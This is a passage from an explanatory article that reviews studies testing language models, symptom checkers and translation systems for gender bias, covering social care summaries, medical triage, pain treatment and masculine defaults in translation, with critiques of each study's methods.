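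A difference too rare to be statistically significant can still matter to one person. BART used "unwise" 12 times for women and five times for men, which could easily be chance. But it added a sentence to one woman's summary saying that she "continues to make unwise decisions about her care needs", and left it out of the man's. A social worker who read that sentence might judge the woman differently.

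### A biased scorer and a model that prepared its own test

Rickman planned to use three sentiment scorers. Before scoring any summaries, Rickman ran all three on the 617 pairs of original notes, where a fair scorer should give the woman's and man's versions of a note the same result. Two scorers did, with any differences small enough to be due to chance. The third, based on the DistilBERT model, rated the men's versions as more negative, so Rickman dropped it.

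In an appendix to Rickman's working paper, the faulty scorer rated notes about men 0.007 lower on a scale from 0 to 1. Regard, one of the two remaining scorers, later found a gap of about the same size in Gemma's summaries. The scales are not directly comparable, but a tester who had used only the faulty scorer could have found a gap for Llama 3 as well. Large samples make a small, consistent fault in the scorer look more significant, so they do not protect against this error.

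The other weakness is that Rickman tested Llama 3 on notes it had edited. Rickman used Llama 3 to correct spelling and punctuation in every note and then to swap the sex. Rickman discarded pairs in which the number of sentences or words, apart from words such as "man" and "woman", had changed. This was sensible, but it also removed notes that Llama 3 had rewritten differently for women and men, so the remaining notes may have been ones on which Llama 3 was unusually consistent.

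This is a reason to be cautious about the finding of no significant differences for Llama 3, but it doesn't explain Gemma's gap well. Both models received the same texts, so a serious fault in the swapping should have affected Llama 3's summaries too. Rickman also repeated the test with about 400 synthetic notes and again found significant differences for Gemma and none for Llama 3. Future testers could avoid the problem by swapping words with fixed rules or with a model that is not part of the test.

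The results are also old by the standards of language models. The Guardian's *AI tools used by English councils downplay women’s health issues, study finds* (2025) reported that Google said it had never recommended Gemma for medical use, and that the model was already in its third generation, which Google expected to perform better. That expectation is not a test result, and Rickman's findings do not show how Gemma's successors or the leading models of late 2026 perform.

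According to LSE, more than half of England's local authorities use language models to support social workers, but it is unclear which models. A council could run the test on its own system, since Rickman has published the code and the synthetic notes.

### Typos, tone and gender markers in patient messages

Patients also write to chatbots directly, and their messages contain typos, emotional language and clues to their sex. In *The Medium is the Message*, Gourabathina, Gerych and colleagues (2025) tested whether such details change a model's advice. They used 61 cancer cases generated by GPT-4 and 147 health questions from Reddit, after removing cases that depended on the patient's sex.

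The researchers edited each text in nine ways, then gave the original and edited versions to GPT-4, two sizes of Llama 3 and a medical model called Palmyra-Med. They extracted three decisions from each answer: whether the patient should manage the problem at home, whether they should visit a clinician, and whether they should receive a resource such as a lab test. They ran every version three times. For some cases, they could also check the advice against clinicians' answers.

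Because the models' answers vary from run to run, Gourabathina and colleagues subtracted the change they saw when they reran the original message. The table gives the remaining change in advice about managing at home, averaged over the four models. The last column counts only cases in which the new advice was to manage at home and the clinicians disagreed.

| Edit | Advice changed, in either direction | Patient wrongly told to manage at home |
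|---|---|---|
| Colorful language | 12.9 points | 5.9 points |
| Uncertain language | 9.8 points | 2.3 points |
| Sex swapped | 7.8 points | 5.1 points |
| Gender markers removed | 7.4 points | 3.3 points |
| Typos | 7.0 points | 1.8 points |
| Exclamation marks | 6.8 points | 3.1 points |
| Extra spaces | 6.4 points | 3.1 points |
| All lowercase | 6.0 points | 4.6 points |
| All uppercase | 5.4 points | 2.9 points |

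Swapping the patient's sex changed the models' advice only slightly more often than adding typos or exclamation marks did. It led the models to wrongly advise staying at home more often than most other edits did, but the margins of error overlap. The results are better evidence that these models were unstable than that they were especially sensitive to sex.

MIT News' *LLMs factor in unrelated information when recommending medical treatments* reports a 7 to 9 percent increase in suggestions to manage at home. In the paper, that range refers to advice that changed in either direction, and the increase in advice to manage at home was about 5 points.

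The "sex swapped" row also combines women rewritten as men with men rewritten as women, so it cannot show which sex received worse advice. To find out, Gourabathina and colleagues compared the women in their data with the men. After most edits, the models were more likely to drop a recommendation to see a clinician if the patient was a woman, including when clinicians thought a visit was necessary. Women were also more likely to be wrongly advised to manage at home, even though advice about managing at home changed more often for men after several of the edits.

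The paper shows most of these gaps only in charts. Its text gives a number for just one, about 7% more errors for women than for men after the researchers inserted extra spaces. MIT News presents this as a general result, but the paper reports it only for that edit.

These women and men were different patients with different illnesses, so this part of the study compares error rates by sex and is not a swap test. If more of the women's messages described borderline cases, the advice they received would have changed more easily even if sex had no effect on the models' output. The researchers could have checked this with the swapped texts they already had, by comparing the advice each patient received when described as a woman and when described as a man.

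**Removing gender markers** changed the models' advice 7.4 percentage points more often than a rerun did, and wrong advice to manage at home rose by 3.3 points. Gourabathina and colleagues then asked each model to guess the patient's sex from the text without markers. The gaps between patients guessed to be women and those guessed to be men were similar to the gaps between actual women and men. They conclude that the gender a model infers matters even when the text does not state it.

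That conclusion goes further than the evidence. The best model guessed correctly only 55% of the time, so the groups were a poor guide to the patients' actual sex. The guesses may have reflected how serious each case seemed. GPT-4, for example, never recommended urgent action for the cancer patients it guessed were women. It may have treated their cases as less urgent because it took the patients for women, or guessed that they were women because their cases seemed mild. Asking for the guess separately doesn't show which explanation is right.

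Gourabathina and colleagues could also have tested for a male default by comparing each message's unmarked version with both a man's and a woman's version, but they compared it only with the original.

Later work has made the effect of sex look smaller. Yang, Levy and colleagues reanalyzed MedPerturb, a related dataset with the same first author, and compared the effects of editing patients' gender and writing style with the effects of paraphrasing. Only 5 of 120 tests were significant, about as many as chance would produce. The reanalysis tested whether the edits changed the advice at all, so it does not directly address the gap between women and men.

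In a follow-up, *Sense and Sensitivity*, Gourabathina, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared five other models, including GPT-4o and Llama 3.3, with ten physicians. They treated the physicians' majority answer on the unedited case as correct and kept only cases where that majority stayed the same after the edit. Averaged over changes to gender and tone, accuracy fell by 3.6 points for GPT-4o and 14.2 for a version of DeepSeek-R1, while the physicians' accuracy rose by 0.8. Keeping only these cases makes the physicians look more stable, but it does not explain why the models changed their advice.

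The follow-up also found that the models tended to recommend more care than the physicians thought necessary, and that edits often increased this tendency. The earlier study had emphasized care that the models withdrew, but the two findings are compatible because a model can recommend too many visits overall and still drop some that patients need. The main results of the follow-up do not compare women with men, so the evidence that women received more wrong advice still comes from the earlier study, which tested older models.

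### Giving the model a gender

People sometimes tell a chatbot to act as a doctor and may specify the doctor's gender. *Gender Bias in Large Language Models for Healthcare* (Liu, Ke and colleagues, 2025) tested whether this changes the model's answers. The study gave six models 117 cases from a diagnostic quiz in the *New England Journal of Medicine*, with the images described in words. Each model answered as a female doctor, a male doctor and a doctor of unspecified gender, while the patient stayed the same.

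The diagnoses were mostly consistent. The three answers were all correct or all wrong in 91% of cases for the least consistent model, Phi-4-mini, and 97% for the most consistent, GPT-4.1. This measure can overstate consistency, because three different wrong diagnoses count as consistent. Consistent models can also be inaccurate. A small version of Gemma 2 was consistent in over 95% of cases but correct in only 48%.

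The models were less consistent when Liu and colleagues asked whether the patient's gender was relevant to the diagnosis. GPT-4.1 gave the same answer for all three doctors in more than 90% of cases, Gemini 2.5 Pro in 81% and a small version of Llama 3.1 in 59%. The Llama model called the patient's gender relevant more often when it answered as a man.

Some of this inconsistency is probably noise. Liu and colleagues ran each prompt three times, but they do not compare the 59% with how often Llama gave the same answer when the doctor's gender stayed the same. The models' answers were also sometimes incoherent. For infectious diseases, GPT-4.1 with no assigned gender rated the patient's gender as relevant in 20% of cases but necessary in 40%, although anything necessary for a diagnosis must also be relevant to it.

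The differences within specialties are based on very few cases. In cardiology, Llama called the patient's gender relevant in 31% of cases as a male doctor and 23% as a female doctor, a difference of one case out of 13. Liu and colleagues suggest, as a hypothetical example, that a model acting as a male doctor might attribute a woman's chest pain to stress while one acting as a female doctor orders heart tests, but the mostly stable diagnoses give this little support. A hospital that assigns its chatbot a gender can test for such an effect by swapping both the doctor's gender and the patient's, so that each version of the chatbot gets the same patient once as a woman and once as a man.

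## Deciding when a different diagnosis or triage answer for women is an error

A swap test can show that a system gives women and men different answers, but not that either answer is wrong, since sex is often relevant to a diagnosis. In the most striking case so far, a language model recommended emergency care for almost every 25-year-old man with a persistent headache and blurred vision, and for almost no 25-year-old woman with the same symptoms. This difference is probably an error, although no doctors judged the answers. Many of the other reported differences are small, go in both directions or could be random.

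To judge a difference, a tester needs to know:

1. whether the patient's sex changes what should happen next
2. who decided what should happen, and on what evidence
3. how often two runs differ when the patient's sex stays the same
4. what the system recommends when the text does not state a sex, which tests for a male default

### Different diagnoses and different actions

Suppose that young women and men with the same symptoms have these chances of each cause. The figures are invented.

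| Cause | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| A condition that mostly affects women | 80% | 30% |
| A brain tumor | 3% | 6% |
| Something less serious | 17% | 64% |

A good system would put the first condition at the top of the list for women but not for men. Whether it should also recommend different care depends on how much risk justifies an emergency scan. If a 1% chance of a tumor is enough, both patients should go to the emergency room, even though the woman's risk is half the man's. If the threshold is 5%, only the man should go.

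Khan and Paasche-Orlow also argue that, for heart attacks, the decision to recommend urgent care should rest on the patient's absolute risk, not on how it compares with the other sex's. They add that this risk is uncertain, especially for women, because trials included fewer of them. Most of the data also comes from people who went to a hospital, who may differ from people who type symptoms into a website.

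Giving women and men the same answer can also be an error. One question in the women's health benchmark by Gruber and colleagues describes a patient with heart failure, fluid in the lungs, and two heart tones picked up by an ultrasound device. The second heartbeat means the patient is pregnant. A model recommended enalaprilat, one of a class of blood pressure drugs that can harm a fetus. It listed pregnancy as a reason to avoid the drug but did not identify this patient as pregnant.

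Such cases have no male version, so a system could give identical answers in every swapped pair and still give dangerous advice to pregnant women. The benchmark tests some of these cases, since 41 of its 96 questions concern obstetrics and gynecology. The best of the 13 models, GPT-5, passed 53% of the questions, and the models often failed to identify patients who needed urgent care.

One person graded all the answers and rejected an answer only if it repeated the error that an expert had found in an earlier model's answer. Answers with different errors passed, so these pass rates may be too high, although the benchmark kept only questions that a model had already answered wrongly.

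### Who sets the right answer

*ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues, 2026) shows how to set a standard before looking for differences. The researchers wrote 60 cases to test OpenAI's consumer health tool. Three physicians independently assigned each case a level of urgency, from monitoring at home to going to the emergency department, using published guidelines and their own judgment. They accepted only one level for half of the cases, and two adjacent levels for the other half because reasonable doctors could disagree.

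The researchers then varied the patient's sex, race and other details, which gave 960 responses. The tool recommended too little urgency in 33 of 64 responses to emergencies, though the emergencies covered only two conditions, severe asthma and a dangerous complication of diabetes. The patient's sex had no significant effect, but the confidence intervals were wide, and Ramaswamy and colleagues say the results did not rule out differences large enough to matter to patients.

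Accepting two levels keeps a tester from counting a reasonable answer as an error, but it can also hide unequal treatment. If a system always gave men the more urgent of two acceptable answers and women the less urgent one, it would make no errors by the physicians' standard but would still treat women and men differently without a medical reason. A tester should therefore count errors and also compare the answers for women and men within the acceptable range.

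When a case has a known diagnosis, the tester can compare accuracy for women and men. *Assessing and mitigating demographic bias in large language models for diagnostic radiology* did this for GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Of 36 text-only comparisons between women and men, two were significant, both for Gemini. It was less accurate for Black women than for Black men with one style of prompt, and more accurate for White women than for White men with another. Chance would produce about two significant results in 36 tests.

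### Headache and blurred vision at three ages

The headache case comes from Qi Han Wong's *Gender-Dependent Diagnostic Substitution in LLM Medical Triage*. The patient describes two weeks of constant headache that painkillers do not relieve, along with blurry vision, nausea on most mornings and spots before the eyes. The last sentence gives the patient's age and sex. Wong ran each version of the case 30 times on three cheaper models of the kind developers are likely to use in symptom checkers. The models had to choose between the emergency room, a doctor's appointment and self-care. The table shows how often they chose the emergency room.

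| Model | Men, 25 | Women, 25 | Men, 38 | Women, 38 | Men, 65 | Women, 65 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 23.3% | 0% | 33.3% | 0% | 90% | 90% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 96.7% | 6.7% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 66.7% | 6.7% | 93.3% | 73.3% | 100% | 100% |

The models probably give young women less urgent answers because of idiopathic intracranial hypertension (IIH), a rise in pressure around the brain that is five to nine times as common in women as in men. Doctors usually manage it through outpatient appointments. Wong argues that the models treat IIH as the likely diagnosis for a young woman and recommend an appointment, whereas for a man they give more weight to a tumor or other mass and recommend the emergency room. At 65, IIH is rare in both sexes, and the gap in recommendations disappears.

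The age pattern supports this explanation, but the diagnoses fit it only partly. At age 25, Claude mentioned IIH for every patient of either sex. It also listed a possible mass in 97% of the men's answers, which set most of them apart from the women's. GPT named a mass for 10 of the 30 men and none of the women, but it sent 20 men to the emergency room, so at least half of those referrals had some other basis. Gemini mentioned a mass for 87% of the 25-year-old women and sent none of them to the emergency room.

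These figures show that diagnosis and urgency often changed together, but not that one caused the other. To test for causation, a tester could give the model a fixed diagnosis and change only the patient's sex. If the gap in urgency disappeared, Wong's explanation would be much stronger. The tester could also reverse the order in Wong's prompt and ask for the level of urgency before the diagnosis.

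This is arguably an error, because these symptoms need urgent assessment whatever their cause, including IIH. By that standard, Claude and GPT failed the young women, and Gemini failed most patients under 40 of both sexes. The models also rated the symptoms as about equally severe in every version, between 7 and 9 out of 10.

However, Wong did not ask clinicians to judge the case and acknowledges that the study cannot determine whether the men's or the women's referral rate was closer to correct. The three options were also crude. Many of the answers recommending a doctor's appointment for a woman called for an urgent or prompt evaluation, so the practical difference may be smaller than it appears in the table.

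Random variation cannot explain Claude's gap at 25. Based on the rates in the table, two runs about a man would give different answers 6% of the time and two runs about a woman 12% of the time, but a run about a man and a run about a woman would differ 90% of the time.

The same calculation for Gemini shows why a tester should not rely on counting changed answers. Two runs about a 25-year-old man would differ 36% of the time, but a run about a man and one about a woman would differ only 23% of the time. By that count, changing the patient's sex seems to matter less than rerunning the same message. To see the gap, the tester has to compare how often Gemini recommends the emergency room for each sex.

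The evidence for Gemini at age 25 is also weaker than the paper's abstract indicates. The abstract gives p < 0.001 for all three models at that age, but the results table gives p = 0.011 for Gemini. Wong corrected for three comparisons, although the table has nine, and so used a cut-off of 0.0167. Correcting for all nine would lower the cut-off to about 0.0056, and Gemini's result at 25 would no longer be significant. Its gap at 38 and the gaps for Claude and GPT at 25 would remain significant.

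All these p-values are for a single message. Thirty runs give a fairly precise estimate of how a model responds to that message, but they don't show how it would respond to chest pain, or even to the same headache described in different words.

### What the models do when the sex is not stated

Wong also tested a version in which the patient was 38 and the message did not state a sex. A male default would make these answers match the answers for the man rather than those for the woman.

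| Sent to the emergency room at 38 | Man | Sex not stated | Woman |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 33% | 17% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 93% | 100% | 73% |

GPT's answers fit a male default. The result with the patient's sex unstated differs from the woman's by eight runs out of 30, which is unlikely to be chance (p is about 0.005 on Wong's test), and from the man's by only two. But the evidence is weak because the man's and woman's rates are not significantly different (p = 0.08). GPT may also have been more cautious when the sex was unstated because it had less information about the patient, which would explain why that rate was the highest of the three.

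We can't tell from Claude's answers whether it assumes a sex by default, because they were the same for everyone. Wong should have tested 25-year-old patients with no sex stated, because Claude's answers for women and men at that age were 90 points apart.

When the prompt didn't state the patient's sex, Gemini's referral rate was halfway between its rates for the man and the woman, but its diagnoses came much closer to a female default. It diagnosed IIH in 93% of these runs, 100% of runs about a woman and 27% of runs about a man. Despite the similar diagnoses, it sent the patient of unstated sex to the emergency room in five runs and never sent the woman, which is another reason to doubt that the diagnosis alone determines the urgency.

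A more direct approach is to ask the model to guess the patient's sex. In *Evaluating the Presence of Sex Bias in Clinical Reasoning by Large Language Models*, Tsintsiper, Wong and colleagues (2026) gave four older models 50 cases that didn't mention sex and told them to answer "male" or "female". They ran each case ten times at each of three settings of temperature, which controls how random the output is. At the middle setting, GPT-4o mini guessed "female" 70% of the time, DeepSeek 61% and Claude 3.7 Sonnet 59%. Gemini 2.0 Flash guessed "female" just over a third of the time.

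These totals don't suggest a general male default, but the guesses varied by specialty. All four models labeled every cardiology and urology answer male, and every psychiatry, rheumatology and hematology answer female. (The paper's discussion lists cardiology among the specialties that models often labeled female, which contradicts its own results.) But the 50 cases cover 44 specialties, so most specialties have only one case. A 100% figure may therefore mean that a model gave the same answer ten times to one patient description.

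For the same reason, the overall percentages are less certain than they look. Tsintsiper and colleagues treat ten runs of 50 cases as 500 separate observations. If a model nearly always repeats its guess, the test effectively has about 50 observations, and the margin of error is about 13 or 14 points. Only GPT-4o mini's preference would then differ clearly from an even split.

A forced guess also can't show whether a model is relying on a stereotype or on knowledge of who gets a disease. If 60% of patients with a condition are women, "female" is the best guess every time. Tsintsiper and colleagues argue that a model reflecting real disease rates would show some uncertainty, but it can hardly do so in a one-word answer. Asking for the probability that the patient is a woman would be more informative. When the researchers let the models decline to answer, GPT-4o mini always declined, and the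 others did so in 58% to 84% of runs.

*Implicit Bias in Large Language Model Diagnosis of Eating Disorders* found that models that had to choose one diagnosis were less likely to choose anorexia or depression for women than for men, the opposite of the usual stereotype. The paper suggests that allowing only one diagnosis may have contributed to this result.

None of these guesses shows whether a model treats a patient of unspecified sex as a man. Tsintsiper and colleagues could have tested this, because they had a version of every case without the patient's sex, but they asked for diagnoses only for the male and female versions.

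### Random variation between diagnosis lists

In another part of the study, the models listed the five most likely diagnoses for each patient. Clinicians had written the 50 cases so that the patient's sex should not affect the initial diagnostic process. At the middle temperature, the woman's and the man's lists differed by at least one diagnosis in 58% of cases for DeepSeek and Gemini, 66% for Claude and 78% for GPT-4o mini.

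Two lists count as different even if only the fifth diagnosis changes, so this figure can overstate the effect. A better measure is the number of shared diagnoses divided by the number of distinct diagnoses across both lists. Two lists of five that share four diagnoses contain six distinct ones, so they score 4/6, or 0.67. The models averaged between 0.66 and 0.78, so the typical pair of lists differed by about one diagnosis or less.

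Tsintsiper and colleagues also didn't compare lists for patients of the same sex. They combined the ten runs for each sex into one list, then compared the woman's list with the man's. Two combined lists for the same woman might also have differed by a diagnosis. GPT-4o mini's average score fell from 0.76 at the lowest temperature to 0.50 at the highest for the same patients, which suggests that randomness was important. At the lowest temperature, 54% to 66% of the pairs still differed, which could be due to sex or to the remaining randomness.

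Splitting the runs would show whether the man's and woman's lists differ by more than random variation. The tester makes one list from five of the man's runs and another from his other five, and measures how much they overlap. The tester then does the same with five of the man's runs and five of the woman's. If the overlap is equally high both times, the differences between the man's and woman's lists are no larger than random variation would produce. In each comparison, both lists must come from the same number of runs, because lists built from fewer runs vary more.

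Even that control is incomplete, because rewording alone can change a model's answer. When Yang, Levy and colleagues reanalysed the effects of edits to patients' gender and writing style, 14 of 24 results exceeded the variation between repeated runs, but only two of those also exceeded the effect of a paraphrase.

*EQUITRIAGE* includes both kinds of control and reports the direction of the changes. It used 9,346 pairs of emergency cases based on records from a Boston hospital, and five models assigned each case one of five levels of urgency. When the researchers gave Gemini 3 Flash the same 499 cases twice, its answer changed in two. Swapping the patient's name and sex changed between 9.9% and 43.8% of answers, depending on the model.

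The DeepSeek-V3.1 results are the most informative, because the researchers also changed the name and the sex separately:

| Edit | Answers that changed | Changes that made the woman's case less urgent, per change that did so for the man |
|---|---|---|
| New name, same sex | 9.9% | 1.02 |
| New sex, same name | 11.0% | 1.57 |
| Both | 12.0% | 2.15 |

The last figure in the first row is a check, since that edit did not change anyone's sex. Changing the name alone altered almost as many answers as changing the sex, but favored neither sex. Changing the sex moved women toward less urgent care more often than men. For chest pain, swapping both the name and the sex put the woman at a less urgent level in 91 pairs and the man in 10. The corresponding Gemini results are harder to interpret because the researchers ran the separate edits through a different online service from the original cases.

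Nemotron 3 Super changed its answers most often but slightly disadvantaged men, so a high rate of changed answers is a poor guide to whether women fare worse. DeepSeek's ratios compare each woman with her male counterpart rather than with a correct answer, so they do not show how many women received the wrong level of urgency. For chest pain, though, the ratio of nine to one is large enough that clinicians should review those 101 pairs.

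### Three symptom checkers, one run each

Khan and Paasche-Orlow tested public symptom checkers from Ada Health, Isabel Healthcare and Docus AI in March 2026. They wrote four cases: a heart attack or related condition with chest pressure, the same without it, a blood clot in the lung, and a panic attack. They entered each case once for a man called John and once for a woman called Jane, both in their forties. The table compares the rank or probability each program gave the intended diagnosis.

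| Case | Isabel | Docus | Ada |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heart condition with chest pressure | Lower for Jane | Same | Slightly lower for Jane |
| Heart condition without chest pressure | Higher for Jane | Lower for Jane | Lower for Jane |
| Blood clot in the lung | Same | Higher for Jane | Lower for Jane |
| Panic attack | Same | Same | Same |

Jane fared worse in five of the twelve comparisons and better in two. If each of those seven differences had been equally likely to favor either patient, a split at least this uneven would occur about 45% of the time. Some differences mattered less than others. With chest pressure, Isabel ranked a heart attack first for John but third for Jane, behind pneumonia and angina. Ada ranked it first for both, with a chance of 5 in 10 for John and 4 in 10 for Jane, and either figure would justify emergency care. Equal results can also be poor, since Isabel ranked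 panic attack 18th of 22 diagnoses for both patients.

When the symptoms did not include chest pressure, Ada estimated a 6% chance of a heart attack for John and 3% for Jane. Heart attacks are more common in men at this age, so a lower figure for Jane may be accurate. But if doctors would send anyone with a 2% chance to the emergency room, the difference should not affect the advice. Ada gave the heart attack entry the same emergency label for both patients but listed it third for John and fifth for Jane, so Jane would have been more likely to overlook it.

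Docus's answer to the same case is harder to defend. It rated the chance of a heart condition as high for John but moderate for Jane. Its explanation for John was that such conditions can cause jaw and back pain "especially in males", while Jane's report described unusual symptoms as occurring "especially in women". The research that Khan and Paasche-Orlow cite supports only the statement about women. If Jane's symptoms are typical of women with heart conditions, they don't justify giving her a lower probability. Docus also described immediate medical attention as "crucial" for John but prompt evaluation as only "important" for Jane.

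That contradiction is a fault in those two reports, but a single run can't show how often Docus would repeat it. The researchers always entered John's case before Jane's, so the order may have affected the results. They also wrote the cases themselves, and no independent panel confirmed the right answers. They reasonably describe their results as a source of hypotheses and call for larger audits with repeated runs.

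### Pain cases in which sex should not matter

Unwarranted differences are easier to recognize in pain treatment, because two patients with the same injury and signs of pain should usually receive the same relief. Human clinicians often don't provide it. In one emergency department study, 45% of women and 56% of men received an opioid, although their pain scores were similar.

Young and Matthews (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?*, tested whether language models reproduce such differences. They tested 17 models in 24 configurations on six cases of their own and 50 written by clinicians, varying the patient's race and sex. They compared each patient with a White man on the same case, using the same random seed, a number that fixes a model's random choices. Unlike in *EQUITRIAGE*, which they also carried out, they found almost no differences, and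 none of the 1,386 comparisons was significant after correction for multiple tests.

Young and Matthews also tested for equivalence, which gives stronger evidence that any difference is small than a non-significant result does. An equivalence test checks whether the data rule out any difference larger than a set margin. All the differences in pain ratings were within one point on a scale from 0 to 10, and on the clinicians' cases, 237 of 238 were within a quarter of a point. The opioid results were less precise. In their first set of tests, they could not rule out differences of about 20 percentage points, almost twice the gap between women and men in the emergency department study.

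The choice of model affected the opioid dose far more than the patient's sex did. The White man in these cases received the higher dose in 6% of responses from one configuration and 93% from another.

Very large tests have the opposite problem, because they can make trivial differences statistically significant. *Demographic prompt cues shift clinical recommendations in multimodal large language models* covers 25,380 assessments of dental X-rays. Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave women a significantly better outlook than men, but the difference was 0.04 points on a five-point scale, too small to affect a patient's treatment. GPT-5.4 showed no effect of sex. Claude Sonnet 4.6 also produced the 90-point gap in the headache case, so a negligible difference on one medical task is not evidence that a model will treat women and men alike on another.

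## Why translation systems choose masculine forms

Machine translation systems learn from existing translations, in which masculine words for people usually outnumber feminine ones. When an English sentence doesn't show whether a doctor is a man or a woman, a system translating it into Spanish tends to write the form that was more common in its training text. This training can lead the system to use the masculine form even when the sentence shows that the doctor is a woman.

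### One sentence into Spanish

"The doctor finished her shift" should become "La doctora terminó su turno" if the shift is the doctor's own. A system writes its translation from left to right, one word or part of a word at a time, and calculates a probability for each possible next piece. It must therefore choose the doctor's gender at the first word, "El" or "La". The only clue is "her", the fourth word of the English sentence.

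The system has the whole English sentence before it starts writing. It uses attention, which controls how much each word contributes to the system's internal representation of another. To produce "La doctora", it must connect "her" with "doctor" strongly enough to outweigh the link between "doctor" and "el doctor". If it fails, it writes "El doctor terminó su turno". Because "su" can mean "his" or "her", someone who reads only the Spanish can't tell that the doctor was a woman.

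*Are We Paying Attention to Her?* (Manna, Alishahi and colleagues, 2025) tested three open translation models on pairs of English sentences that differed only in "he" or "she". All three gave the correct Italian word for both a male and a female librarian, but none used the feminine "la meccanica" for a mechanic referred to as "she". Depending on the model, 62% to 82% of the correctly translated pairs concerned jobs associated with women. The models could use a pronoun to choose the gender of a job title, but "she" seldom led to a feminine form when the job was associated with men.

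A model can give more attention to a pronoun without choosing the correct gendered form more often. Manna and colleagues (2026) compared Llama 2 with two models built from it. The first had further training on multilingual text, including translations. The second also had instruction tuning, which trains a model on example requests and good answers. In two parts of the network that responded strongly to feminine pronouns, the multilingual training raised attention to the pronoun from 0.11 to 0.17 and from 0.12 to 0.16, on a scale from 0 to 1. But the share of women for whom the model chose the correct form stayed at 23%. It rose to 52% after instruction tuning, although attention barely changed. These are correlations, and the researchers measured attention only in pairs that the models had translated correctly, so the figures don't show what went wrong in the others.

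### When the sentence gives no clue

"The doctor finished the shift" has no pronoun to indicate the doctor's sex, so a model's choice between masculine and feminine forms has to come from training. Training adjusts the model to give high probabilities to the translations in its training text. If 60 of every 100 similar sentences in that text have "el doctor", the model will learn a probability of roughly 0.6 for the masculine.

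*Leveraging Large Language Models to Measure Gender Representation Bias* (Derner, Sansalvador de la Fuente and colleagues, 2024) measured this imbalance in four collections of Spanish text with English translations, all widely used to train translation systems. GPT-4 Turbo identified the nouns and pronouns that referred to people and recorded each word's grammatical gender. European Parliament proceedings had about four masculine references for every feminine one, and news articles had five to six.

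The English side was more balanced. In a sample of 1,000 sentence pairs from the Parliament, the Spanish had 677 gendered references to people, while the English had 55 words such as "he", "she" and "woman". The English count is too low because it used a short word list that left out titles such as "Mrs". Still, the difference suggests that the Spanish assigned a gender, usually masculine, to many people whose gender was not marked in English. A system trained on these pairs will learn to do the same.

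Part of the imbalance comes from the convention of using the masculine as a generic form. Suppose a collection of Spanish text has 100 references to doctors: 40 to women, 40 to men, and 20 to mixed groups or people of unknown gender. Writers who follow the convention will use the masculine for the last 20, so the collection will have 60 masculine forms and 40 feminine ones. A model trained on this text will learn to favor the masculine even though women and men appear equally often.

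Whether masculine words outnumber feminine ones depends on the language and type of text. *The Gender-GAP Pipeline* (2023) found more masculine than feminine words on average in three multilingual datasets, but feminine words were more common in Danish and Lithuanian web text.

### How a slight preference becomes a fixed choice

If a translation model gives the masculine form a probability of 60% in each ambiguous sentence and always writes the more likely form, all of those sentences will come out masculine. Sampling, which picks a form at random according to the model's probabilities, would make about 60% of them masculine.

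Real models have different probabilities for different jobs. The second row of this invented example has the same average probability as the first but a different result:

| Model's probability for the masculine | Masculine share if it always writes the likelier form | Masculine share with sampling |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 for all ten jobs | 100% | 60% |
| 0.65 for eight jobs, 0.4 for two | 80% | 60% |
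| 0.4 for all ten jobs | 0% | 40% |

The last row shows that this process favors the commoner form, whichever gender it is.

Conventional translation systems usually use beam search, which keeps several promising partial translations at each step and outputs the most probable full translation it finds. Saunders, Sallis and Byrne (2021) note in *First the Worst* that beam search can amplify a model's demographic biases.

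Roberts, Liang and colleagues (2020), in *Decoding and Diversity in Machine Translation*, compared beam search with sampling for translation from German into English. The system produced 35% of the instances of "she" in the human translations with sampling, but only 4% with beam search. However, because beam search gives better translations overall, the researchers stopped training the beam search model early so that the two would match in quality. With so little training, that model may have learned less about "she".

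Their tests of fully trained models avoid this problem and also show that search favors the more common pronoun. This was the masculine pronoun in translations into English and "sie" in translations into German. "Sie" means "she" but also "they" and, when capitalized, "you".

Sampling has drawbacks as a remedy. With sampling, Roberts and colleagues' fully trained model scored 14 points lower on BLEU, which measures overlap with human translations on a scale from 0 to 100. Sampling also adds errors when the sentence indicates the gender. If a model gives "la doctora" a probability of 0.8 because the sentence includes "her", choosing the likelier form is always right, while sampling is wrong one time in five. It could also switch between masculine and feminine forms for the same doctor from one sentence to the next.

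### Stereotypes about jobs

The gendered form a system chooses also depends on the job. *Mitigating Gender Bias in Machine Translation with Target Gender Annotations* (2020) gives the example "The secretary asked for details." If nothing indicates the secretary's gender, a system selects the most common translation, which is often the stereotypical one.

*Assessing Gender Bias in Machine Translation* (Prates, Avelar and Lamb, 2018) made this problem widely known. In April 2018, the researchers used Google Translate to translate sentences such as "he or she is an engineer" into English from twelve languages that do not mark the person's gender in such sentences. They tested 1,019 occupations. The table shows the results for four of the languages and the average for all twelve. The rows do not add up to 100% because the researchers' software could not identify a pronoun in some translations.

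| Translated from | Masculine pronoun | Feminine pronoun | Neutral pronoun |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malay | 88.4% | 3.8% | 0% |
| Japanese | 66.9% | 0% | 24.4% |
| Hungarian | 58.3% | 34.3% | 0% |
| Basque | 5.5% | 0.4% | 58.6% |
| All twelve languages | 58.9% | 11.8% | 15.9% |

The Basque sentences had no pronoun, which probably explains why the Basque results are so different. Some Hungarian results may also be less of a default than they seem. The study's example uses "ápolónő" for "nurse", which ends in "nő" (woman) and means a female nurse, so "she" is the right translation.

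Prates and colleagues compared the pronouns with US employment figures. On average, women held 36% of the jobs in an occupation, three times the share of feminine pronouns. Amplification could account for some of this gap, because a system that always used the likelier pronoun would write "she" only for jobs in which women were the majority, even if it had exact figures for every job.

A system that only amplified employment statistics would almost always write "she" for healthcare support jobs, where 87% of US workers were women. But Google Translate wrote a masculine pronoun for 44% of sentences about these jobs and a feminine one for 25%, so amplification can't be the whole explanation. US figures are also an imperfect standard for sentences in Malay or Hungarian.

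A translation system's choice of gender may depend more on people's beliefs about jobs than on who does them. *How to Measure Gender Bias in Machine Translation* (Farkas and Németh, 2020) compared Google's translations from Hungarian with employment statistics and with a Hungarian survey on which jobs people see as masculine or feminine. The translations were closer to the survey results than to the employment statistics. The paper found bias against both genders, but much more often against women.

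In December 2018, Google began offering both feminine and masculine versions of some translations. It explained that its system had learned from translations on the web and so favored the masculine for words such as "doctor" and "strong", and the feminine for "nurse" and "beautiful".

### Clues outside the sentence

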